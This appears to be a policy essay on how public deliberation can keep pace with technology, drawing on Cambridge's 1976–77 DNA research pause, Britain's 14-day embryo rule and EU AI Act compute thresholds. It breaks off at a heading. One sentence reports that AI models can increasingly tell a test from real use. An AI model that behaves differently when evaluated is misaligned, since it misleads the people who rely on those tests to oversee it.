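A law can connect a panel to decisions in advance. Since 2011, France has had to hold public debates before it changes its laws on bioethics, so the legislative timetable determines when people deliberate. The yearly review of high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act offers a similar opportunity. If a standing panel had existed in 2024, its members could have raised deepfakes at the next review, and the Commission would have had a decision to make while those members were still serving.

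## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77: research paused while residents deliberated

A standing panel can shorten the preparation for a decision, but the technology keeps changing while its members meet. A community can instead pause research while it deliberates. The best-known case is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council halted the riskier kinds of genetic research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had a board of residents study whether the work was safe. In February 1977 the council turned the board's recommendations into law.

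### The technique and the laboratory

In recombinant DNA research, scientists use enzymes to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, often so that a bacterium will carry and copy the new combination. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that another scientist telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the virus's genes would end up in a bacterium that grows in people's intestines.

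Scientists were the first to pause, after Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in July 1974 asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one would have given bacteria new kinds of resistance, and the other would have joined animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says this moratorium was the first in the history of science and that scientists everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume the research with precautions.

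The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned those precautions into guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and called for weakened bacteria in riskier experiments. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university had announced a public meeting about the renovation in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and a local weekly put it on the cover in June 1976.

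That article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities when an isolated laboratory might be safer. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

### The moratorium

The council held hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearings, Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Some later historians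 say the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but *Current Opinion* was written that year and is probably more reliable on this. The council later extended the pause to about six months.

The council could have ordered a halt, though the phrase "good faith" suggests a request. Scheffler explains that Massachusetts cities had long had broad powers to prohibit anything they judged a danger to public health.

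### Who sat on the board and what the city asked

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and explained his choice in a memo (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the hazards and most of those who understood the subject had already taken a side.

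The nine people chosen included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease physician. None was a molecular biologist. The acting health commissioner, who was to chair the board, gave up the right to vote on it because of a possible conflict of interest. Because members were not chosen by lottery, the board was not a citizens' assembly in the strict sense, and its quality depended heavily on the judgement of one official.

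The city asked whether P3 research on recombinant DNA might harm public health in Cambridge. This question was much narrower than the Belgian AI panel's mandate, and a pending decision depended on the answer. The board could hire consultants, see the plans for the laboratory and request reports from the universities' safety committees.

Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, regretted that the board's narrow review did not examine who would profit from genetic engineering or what its ecological effects might be. The board wrote that the controversy raised profound philosophical issues beyond the scope of its charge, and it called for the broadest possible public discussion of them. It probably could not have settled those issues in a few months.

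### How residents tested the experts

Members met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. That total of 100 hours roughly matches the OECD's average working time for a full assembly.

The board ran its sessions somewhat like a trial, hearing both sides and questioning witnesses ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. Members could not check the biology, but they could ask what each assurance was based on. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who sat on the board, wrote in a comment published with Park and Thacher's article that many claims of safety were based on analogy or very little data. Some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working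 laboratory. The board also considered illnesses that might take years to appear, so it asked for a national registry of people who did this research.

This method needs experts who disagree in public. Cambridge had them on the same campus, so board members did not have to think of every objection themselves. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

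### From report to law

The board agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra local safeguards. It reported to the health commissioner in December 1976, and the council received the report in January. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to adopt the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

The ordinance required laboratories to write safety manuals, train their staff and test whether their modified bacteria resisted common antibiotics. They also had to check, as far as the technology allowed, whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. P3 experiments had to use EK2 bacteria, a certified weakened type, and the city banned work that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

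The city also set up a permanent Biohazards Committee to review research proposals, visit laboratories and recommend changes to the rules. Dalton described it as a five-member board in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

Accounts differ on how much Cambridge's rules added to the federal guidelines. The Harvard Crimson calls the rules only slightly more stringent, while Park and Thacher call them significantly stricter. Scheffler quotes a letter from David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complaining that Cambridge had forbidden research that was "legal by NIH" standards. So the additions did constrain someone, as only a few of the Belgian panel's messages did.

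The process took about seven and a half months from the first hearing to the ordinance. At a doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon of the best AI systems would grow 3.4-fold in that period. Cambridge was no faster than a typical process today, but its decision came in time because the universities were not allowed to start the research before the board had finished.

### Which rules lasted

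The technical judgement behind the P3 laboratory went out of date first. In the late 1970s, studies indicated that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was very hard to turn into a pathogen, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, notes that Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 experiments, because by the time it was ready, scientists could do the same work in an ordinary one.

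The ordinance required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines "or any amendment thereof", so when the NIH changed its rules, the rules in Cambridge changed too, without a new assembly or a new law. The council also required the Biohazards Committee to approve in advance any experiment in Cambridge that the NIH had moved to a lower level of containment than in 1976. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022), which contains a text from 1993, gives the health commissioner 60 days to act on a federal amendment, after which the amendment counts as approved.

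This is close to what defenders of principle-level mandates recommend, although the board wrote detailed rules as well as principles, and the city gave officials a way to update the rules.

The arrangement nearly failed from neglect. Scheffler found that by spring 1979 the committee had lost too many members to function legally. A 1978 ordinance had also accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules. The mistake came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a Swiss-based biotechnology company, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their federal grants, but a private company did not.

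Cambridge could recover because former board members were still available. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three of them advised the new committee in December 1977 on how to monitor research. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that three years later the council revived the original board and asked it to study commercial manufacturing. A temporary body can therefore revisit its advice if an authority reconvenes it while its members still live nearby and remember the subject.

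The second inquiry raised questions that nobody had needed to ask in 1976. Scheffler writes that the board learned that many buildings around Biogen's site used leaky wooden sewers more than a century old, and that Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste. In April 1981 the council voted 8–1 to extend the rules to private companies, with Vellucci opposed. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that companies also had to share the cost of enforcement.

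The committee still exists, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*, the committee issues permits for research and manufacturing with recombinant or synthetic biological agents, and for some other work with dangerous germs. Its *Agenda* (2026) for 10 September lists recent inspections at AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, among others.

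### What became of biotechnology in Cambridge

Cambridge's strict rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Cambridge Day reported in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies held permits in the city, and that no known public health crisis had resulted from recombinant DNA research anywhere. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the ordinance helped anchor the industry there.

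Scheffler's research in company archives supports part of that argument. Biogen wanted permission that would last, and one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. It then met organised opposition in Boston before settling in Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked the city's committee for proof that a company had official approval.

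But Biogen's advisers also said that the laboratory had to be close to MIT or Harvard, and companies might have come for that reason under almost any rules. The industry also grew quickly in California, where some firms chose towns for their lighter regulation. There is good evidence that the ordinance did little lasting harm to biotechnology in Cambridge, but weaker evidence that it caused the boom.

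In Leber's view, historians turned a fairly modest episode, in which the city mostly adopted federal guidelines, into a model of public participation. They relied heavily on a collection of interviews and recordings at MIT that concentrated on Cambridge, and Krimsky, a member of the board, wrote one of the standard histories. The ordinance, the votes and the surviving committee are well documented. But the claim that residents brought a dangerous science under control is harder to defend, since the science turned out to be much less dangerous than its critics feared.

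### Where the research went

Critics of local pauses object that the work will move elsewhere, and in Cambridge some of it did. Tom Maniatis had just been appointed at Harvard when the moratorium began. Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis* recounts that Maniatis never moved into the laboratory and instead went to Cold Spring Harbor in New York State, where he helped make the first full-length copy of a mammalian gene. After reading that Cambridge had extended the moratorium, he left for the California Institute of Technology and returned to Harvard some years later.

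The ordinance had similar effects. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and Cold Spring Harbor while they waited for their own laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, feared delays under the Cambridge rules and did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

So the pause slowed research in Cambridge much more than it slowed the field. This mattered less because the council wanted to protect its own residents from a leak, and an experiment in New York was unlikely to infect them. The scientists who left still faced some regulation. In California, Maniatis had to build a special laboratory where researchers changed clothes on entering and sterilised everything that came out. The NIH guidelines also set a minimum standard for federally funded work across the country.

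### What the pause achieved

A pause helps deliberation by keeping a choice open until the advice arrives. Without a moratorium, Harvard could have built its laboratory while residents were still reading about bacteria. A pause also changes who suffers from delay. The universities needed an answer, so they had good reason to cooperate with the board.

A pause is also one response to Collingridge's dilemma, because it prolongs the period when society can still steer a technology easily. But it does little to show what the technology's effects will be, and may even delay that knowledge. Fredrickson quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could determine whether the hazards were real without experimenting. In Cambridge, the more reassuring evidence came after the board had reported, partly from research elsewhere.

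A pause can also become permanent. Park and Thacher report that a proposal to ban P3 and P4 research in Cambridge indefinitely narrowly failed. The fixed term, the specific question and the board's deadline helped keep the moratorium temporary. These limits made the pause useful for deliberation, though those who favour a pause mainly to stop a technology might see them as a weakness.

### How far the conditions hold for frontier AI

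Some conditions in Cambridge resemble those in AI today. A few companies develop the most capable AI systems, and doing so requires large data centres that are hard to hide. A pause could also be partial, as in 1976, when less risky experiments continued. A government could halt the training of much more capable models but leave existing ones in use.

Checking compliance would be harder with AI. A P3 laboratory had dedicated rooms and special equipment, and inspectors could see whether anyone was using them. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the company's computers or records.

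Authority is a bigger problem. Cambridge had power over Harvard and MIT, the two institutions that mattered, and neither could move elsewhere. No city has that power over frontier AI. Snohomish County could pause the construction of data centres within its borders, but companies could build them somewhere else. A national government could stop the companies under its jurisdiction, but not their foreign rivals, so one 2026 proposal would let a global assembly decide the pace of AI development.

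Waiting would also have more serious consequences for AI companies than it did for Cambridge biologists, who lost months of work and perhaps the chance to make a discovery first. If one AI company stopped for six months while its rivals continued, it could fall far behind and lose customers and investors, and its government might fear a military disadvantage. People who would benefit from better systems would also have to wait.

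The voluntary moratorium of 1974 is in some ways a better precedent than the one in Cambridge, because it covered the whole field and scientists kept to it without a law. But most of them worked in universities, depended on a few public funders and expected to resume within a year. Companies behaved differently when they entered the field. Scheffler describes how Biogen at first spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single city or nation could control it. Frontier AI is already a commercial industry, with much more money at stake than there was in biotechnology in 1980.

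Moving the work would also defeat the purpose of a local pause on AI. Cambridge residents were safer from a leak if the experiment took place in another state, but a model trained in another country can still reach them over the internet. It can also reach people who use it to commit fraud or attack computer systems. A pause meant to prevent such harms has to cover nearly everyone able to train a comparable model.

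Local authorities can still do what Cambridge did and pause an activity while residents deliberate, provided they control that activity. Snohomish County's council, for example, could have stopped its departments from buying new AI tools until its assembly reported. No company could have evaded that rule by moving, and the county would have lost only a few months' use of the tools.

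## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research: a line that science caught up with

Cambridge kept a decision open by pausing research for a few months. Britain instead set a lasting legal limit on research with human embryos. An Act of 1990 makes it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. If a society can decide once what it will not accept, and that decision stays useful for decades, slow deliberation is much less of a problem. The 14-day limit tests this idea, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long when Parliament set it, and now they can.

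### An appointed committee

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the British government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The inquiry published its findings in July 1984 as the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), which describes a public sense that "events were moving too fast for their implications to be assimilated", a concern similar to the one people now express about AI.

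Ministers appointed the 16 members of the Warnock committee, which was not a citizens' assembly. The government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1984) lists doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian among them. One member, Anne McLaren, was a leading expert on how mammals develop, whereas the review board in Cambridge had no molecular biologist. The public took part mostly through organisations that sent evidence, and the committee regretted that it had not heard from a wider range of minority and special interest groups. Members deliberated in the sense used here. They reported that their feelings had changed as they examined the evidence, and they tried to base their advice on arguments.

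The inquiry took almost two years, about twice as long as an average full assembly. Members knew the science was changing while they met, and decided to respond only to what they knew or could realistically foresee. They also kept their recommendations general and left the details to the government and other bodies.

### Why fourteen days

The committee admitted that there was no obvious biological point at which to stop research, because an embryo develops continuously and each stage depends on the one before. But members thought the public would not be reassured without a precise limit. Organisations that gave evidence had suggested several limits.

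| Proposed limit | What happens in the embryo | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | It begins to implant in the womb | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| Days 11–13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The primitive streak is about to form | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
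| A few days before days 22–23 | The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord starts to close | Some of those who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The Warnock committee set the limit at fourteen days, just before the primitive streak appears. The streak is a heap of cells that forms at one end of the embryo on about the fifteenth day. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so the committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates this choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the fourteen-day figure to a 1979 American government report whose recommendation never became law.

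Warnock wanted the legal limit set in days because inspectors can check a number more easily than a stage of development, according to *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics. Warnock said that "Everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

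The limit was also a compromise between people who believed that an embryo had a right to life from fertilisation and people who saw it as a collection of cells. Seven of the committee's 16 members still dissented from some part of the research proposals. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

### From report to law

Parliament took another six years to act. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons but ran out of time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, noted in 2017 that research had continued in the meantime without legally binding regulation.

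In 1990 members of Parliament chose to permit the research for limited purposes rather than ban it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act prohibits keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day. The Act therefore contains both the biological reason for the limit and a number that an inspector can check. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), a regulator that licenses each research project. The committee had called such a body its most urgent recommendation, and wanted a chair from outside medicine and science.

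More than eight years passed between the start of the inquiry and the Act. The delay did little harm to the limit, since no laboratory could have broken it in the meantime. An AI policy that took so long would probably come too late for most of the decisions it was meant to inform.

### How much of its long life the limit owes to luck

According to *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022), for most of the period since 1984 nobody knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. The law allowed scientists twice as long as they could use. The limit was easy to defend because it stopped no research they were able to do, and this probably did more to preserve it than its clarity or the quality of the compromise.

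In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the fourteen-day limit was ever a moral constraint, because it prohibited something scientists could not yet do, and they asked for an extension once they could. On this view, the limit mainly reassured the public that some things were forbidden.

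Events since 2016 count against the strongest version of that view. That year two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days before stopping. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, by June 2026 laboratories were destroying embryos at 14 days because the law required it, and no longer because the technique failed. The rule therefore restricts research that scientists want to do, and they have obeyed it. PET's director, Sarah Norcross, says in a statement that it also discourages projects that would end shortly before the limit, because researchers find it harder to get permission and money for them.

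The limit has not failed in any of the ways defined earlier. Its main factual premise, that the primitive streak forms at about 15 days, is still true, and it still stops research where Parliament intended. But keeping the limit now has a greater downside, because research after the fourteenth day might help to explain miscarriages and developmental conditions. People can reasonably ask whether the original compromise is still justified, but that is different from saying that the advice has expired.

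### Embryo models and the legal definition

Embryo models pose a more serious problem for the wording of the rule. Scientists can now grow these structures, which resemble early embryos, from human stem cells without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel grew one for eight days, by which point it resembled an embryo of about 14 days. These models fall outside the Act's definition of an embryo, so the limit does not apply to them.

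The Warnock committee had recommended a limit for embryos "derived from in vitro fertilisation", then the only way to produce one in a laboratory. A definition based on how embryos are made fails once there is another way to make them. Extending the Act to embryo models would not be enough, because a limit counted in days means little for a model that can resemble a two-week embryo after eight days.

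British courts had already stretched the definition once. In 2001 a campaign group argued that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined embryos by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. A judge agreed, and Parliament hurriedly banned the cloning of babies. Britain's highest court ruled in 2003 that the Act did cover cloned embryos, since Parliament had clearly meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body however scientists made them. Embryo models would be harder to rule on, because scientists disagree about whether, or when, a model becomes an embryo.

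Why embryos deserve protection is still an open question. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, reports on an ethical framework for this research from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. If embryos deserve protection because of a capacity for pain, for instance, the law could apply the same rule to embryos and embryo models, but someone would have to find out when that capacity develops.

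### Britain asks the public again

At first the new techniques did not change the limit. The Nuffield Council held a workshop on it after the 2016 results. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* reports that the Council's former chair thought Parliament was unlikely to amend the law without a much clearer scientific case.

International guidelines changed first. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that the new guidelines also recommended meaningful public engagement before any change in regulation. The guidelines could not override British law, but they gave supporters of an extension a reason to consult the public.

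Participants in a British public dialogue in 2023 were largely open to a longer limit, though Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports worries that an extension could lead to genetically altered humans. In late 2024 the regulator, the HFEA, recommended a 28-day limit, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA had considered the objection that scientists should first learn more from the existing 14 days, but concluded that the case for extension was stronger.

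Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes a larger dialogue that followed. The Nuffield Council and Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme, commissioned the dialogue. It began with community discussions among 129 people from 21 groups, many of them often overlooked in policy debates. Then about 100 people who broadly reflected the British population met for six sessions in February and March 2026. They heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, and discussed whether to keep the limit, set a new one, or decide case by case.

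The organisers did not ask for a vote on these options. Participants in the second group instead agreed on five principles. Most wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. They also wanted research to benefit the public and to stop before an embryo is sentient or can feel pain. The other principles were strong oversight, better treatment of people who donate embryos, and regulation that stays stable but responds to major discoveries.

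On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an expert body, recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days for embryo research, which would let researchers study how the neural tube closes and organs begin to form. Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce. Only Parliament can make this change, and the limit is still 14 days.

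The recommendation fits the public's principles, but so would several other limits. The Warnock committee noted that nerve tissue begins to form at about 22 days, while working nerve activity probably starts much later. A cautious reading of the red line on pain would therefore set the limit before 30 days, and a less cautious one could allow a later limit. Participants decided that there should be a limit and what it should protect, and a group of specialists then decided where to set it.

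### A limit measured in computing power

The closest equivalent in AI law is a threshold in the EU's AI Act for the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the capacity to cause harm on a large scale, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Growing an embryo past 14 days is a crime, whereas developers who pass the AI threshold take on extra duties to test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

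Like a count of days, a count of operations is fairly easy to check. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they should know before training ends that a model will cross the line. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that a particular model is harmless despite crossing the line.

But while scientists could not reach the embryo limit for more than three decades, outside estimates already put OpenAI's GPT-4 above the EU's number when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Developers would soon have passed even a much higher number. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, developers would reach a limit set at ten times the computing used for the largest existing model in about a year and a half, and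 one set at a hundred times in about three years.

By April 2026 the EU expected dozens of models to pass the figure within months, and experts and governments had urged the European Commission to update it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission had not committed to doing so. It still appears not to have changed the figure, although the EU amended the Act in 2026 (European Parliament Research, 2025, *AI Act*). In November the AI Office presented a review of recent technological developments to the Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so officials at least have material for a revision.

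Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but dangerous models may still fall below it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, and from letting the model use more computing when it answers. Larger training runs still help. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, warns that extra computing at the time of use could undermine rules based on training compute, but is less certain about the effect if companies use that computing to train better models instead.

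Developers can also copy abilities from one model to another through distillation, in which they train a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with only 1,000 examples. The student cannot extend the frontier, since it needs a teacher, but it may acquire a dangerous skill with far less computing of its own. This resembles the problem with embryo models, where the rule describes one way of making the thing that people worry about and someone then finds another.

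### One judgment written as three rules

Suppose a citizens' assembly concludes that no company should release an AI system that would seriously help a person without specialist training make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. A legislature could turn the assembly's judgment into law in at least three ways.

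| Form of the rule | Wording | What an inspector checks | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Nobody may release a model trained with more than 10^25 operations until independent testers have examined it for this danger | Records of the training run | Smaller models gain the same ability, and many harmless ones cross the line |
| Test score | Nobody may release a model that outscores the average expert on a named test of laboratory skills in virology, unless safeguards block the help | Results of an independent test | The questions leak, or the score stops predicting real help |
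| Unacceptable outcome | Nobody may release a system that gives an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon | Whatever evidence bears on the danger | Only if people change their minds |

The compute limit would probably expire first. It expires when it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, which can happen through ordinary progress in training methods even if nobody tries to evade the law. A model that crosses the limit and gets tested is not a sign of expiry, since the rule is then working as intended.

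The test score would last longer because it measures ability directly, regardless of how a developer produced it. But AI systems reached this score quickly. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI. From then on, the rule would depend on whether the safeguards worked, and officials could learn little from the score about how the newest models differ.

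Tests also become less trustworthy with age. Bengio and colleagues warn that many are outdated, that some models have seen the questions during training, and that models can increasingly tell a test from real use. Results also depend on the tester's budget. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing. The law would have to specify that amount and raise it as computing became cheaper. Otherwise, a model could pass the official test but still show a dangerous ability when a criminal spent more on computing.

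The statement of the unacceptable outcome should last longest, but it is the hardest to enforce. A company cannot tell in advance whether a court would consider some piece of help "serious", and a prosecutor might have clear proof only after an attack. The compute limit is the easiest to enforce, since an official can apply it from records before anyone has used the model. The test score is in between, because it needs skilled testers with access to the model.

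Someone also has to keep translating the assembly's judgment into current technical terms under each rule. For the compute limit, an official occasionally revises one number. For the test score, specialists have to write new questions, keep them secret and check that they still predict real danger. The outcome rule requires the most translation, because officials must decide what it means for each important model. Without their decisions, the rule would remain valid but have little effect, like the Belgian panel's broader messages.

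Companies now do much of this translation by deciding which tests to run and when to add safeguards, although they also profit from the release. The EU has begun to build a public alternative. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But shortly before the powers took effect, the evaluation unit had just 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

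A legislature can combine these forms. It could put the outcome in the law, use the computing figure to decide which models to inspect first, and let a regulator replace the tests. The AI Act already works somewhat like this. Its underlying criterion is a model's capabilities, and the Commission can add a model that falls below 10^25 operations, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The outdated number therefore does less harm than it would alone, provided that 36 people can find the dangerous models that fall below it.

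### Whether the public can set a lasting risk threshold

Supporters of public thresholds argue that science can estimate a danger but cannot determine how much danger is acceptable. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the 14-day rule is an ethical question for society. If so, new discoveries need not overturn the public's answer, so a slow process can produce it. People also disagree about who should set thresholds for frontier AI developers. One 2026 proposal would give that task to a global assembly.

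The embryo limit only partly supports this argument, because experts chose fourteen days in 1984 and proposed the replacement in 2026. The public dialogue is better evidence of what ordinary people can do, but its participants agreed on having a firm limit without agreeing on how many days it should be.

Smajdor adds that the public learns about future benefits mainly from scientists who want to do the research. Supporters of a technology can therefore move a moral threshold by promising more, without changing anyone's values. The same could happen with AI, since developers know the most about their systems and have the most to gain from a lenient limit. An assembly would need speakers with no stake in the answer and a record of how earlier promises turned out.

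The two decisions also differ in kind. Many opponents of embryo research think the act itself is wrong, so they can state a limit without estimating a probability. With biological weapons, almost everyone agrees that the outcome would be bad, and the dispute is over how likely it must be to justify withholding a useful system. Members of the public can still judge such trade-offs, but they need risk estimates, which new evidence can change. The ranking of aims would probably last much longer than a probability threshold.

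### When to reopen a limit

A limit that is meant to last still needs a way to change. Britain's embryo law sets no date for reconsidering the 14 days, and Parliament has updated the Act only once, according to PoliticsHome. France's 2021 bioethics law, by contrast, requires Parliament to re-examine the whole law within seven years, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update could mean for embryo models. A fixed date gives campaigners and officials time to prepare, but seven years is far too long to wait between reviews of a technical rule about AI.

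The AI Act instead requires the Commission to amend the computing threshold when technological developments make it necessary, according to Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can do this without a new law, but the duty has no deadline, and the Commission itself judges when a change is necessary. As in Britain, experts have called for a revision, but the number has apparently not changed so far.

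A more useful clause would name an event that requires officials to act. For example, they might have to review a compute limit whenever a model below it matched the dangerous abilities of a model above it in an independent test. Such triggers should allow for either a looser or a stricter limit. Scientists who wanted more time led the calls to reconsider the 14-day rule, but the participants in 2026 asked regulators to respond mainly to evidence of earlier sentience or pain, which could justify a stricter limit.

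Companies have little reason to plan around a limit that they can renegotiate every few months. It would help if officials could update only the number or the test that often, while the outcome that the public ruled out stayed fixed until a citizens' body reconsidered it. Cambridge gave its health commissioner 60 days to act on a federal amendment before the amendment took effect automatically. An AI law could set a similar deadline but apply the stricter rule until officials decided, so that no company could gain by delaying the review.

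## The 2026 three-speed proposal: AI-run consultation first, assemblies later

Even a limit with a good review clause needs a first version, and Britain took eight years to produce its first limit on embryo research. In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a much faster way to write worldwide principles for AI. AI systems would question the public and produce a draft within months, and slower, more careful bodies would correct it later. Landemore, who works at Yale and Oxford and is a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, supports slow deliberation but takes the objection about time seriously.

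### Three speeds

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that if there were a few years to spare, the right course would be to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. (With Audrey Tang, she has also called for a global assembly on the pace of AI.) But she fears there may not be time, so she would begin with an online consultation run through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, each of which has around a billion monthly users. The AI systems would ask people what they want the technology to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

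| Tier | What people do | What AI systems do | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-mediated consultation | Answer questions individually | Interview people and combine their answers | A short interim draft that also shows where regions disagree | Within months |
| Online deliberation | Talk to one another live | Facilitate the discussions | A fuller text that corrects or replaces parts of the draft | Slower, with no date given |
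| Assemblies | Meet in local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, then in a global assembly | No set role | A text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones | Several years |

Landemore expects the finished text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and violators would damage their reputations. She adds that countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips, though other countries would have to agree to impose those penalties.

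Speed matters here mainly because companies and governments are already settling these questions, and a slow consultation could come too late to influence their decisions. It does little to protect this draft from outdated premises, because the questions are lasting and people's answers would probably change little in a year. Landemore names one decision the public could still influence, the next revision of the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models.

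### The 2023 experiment

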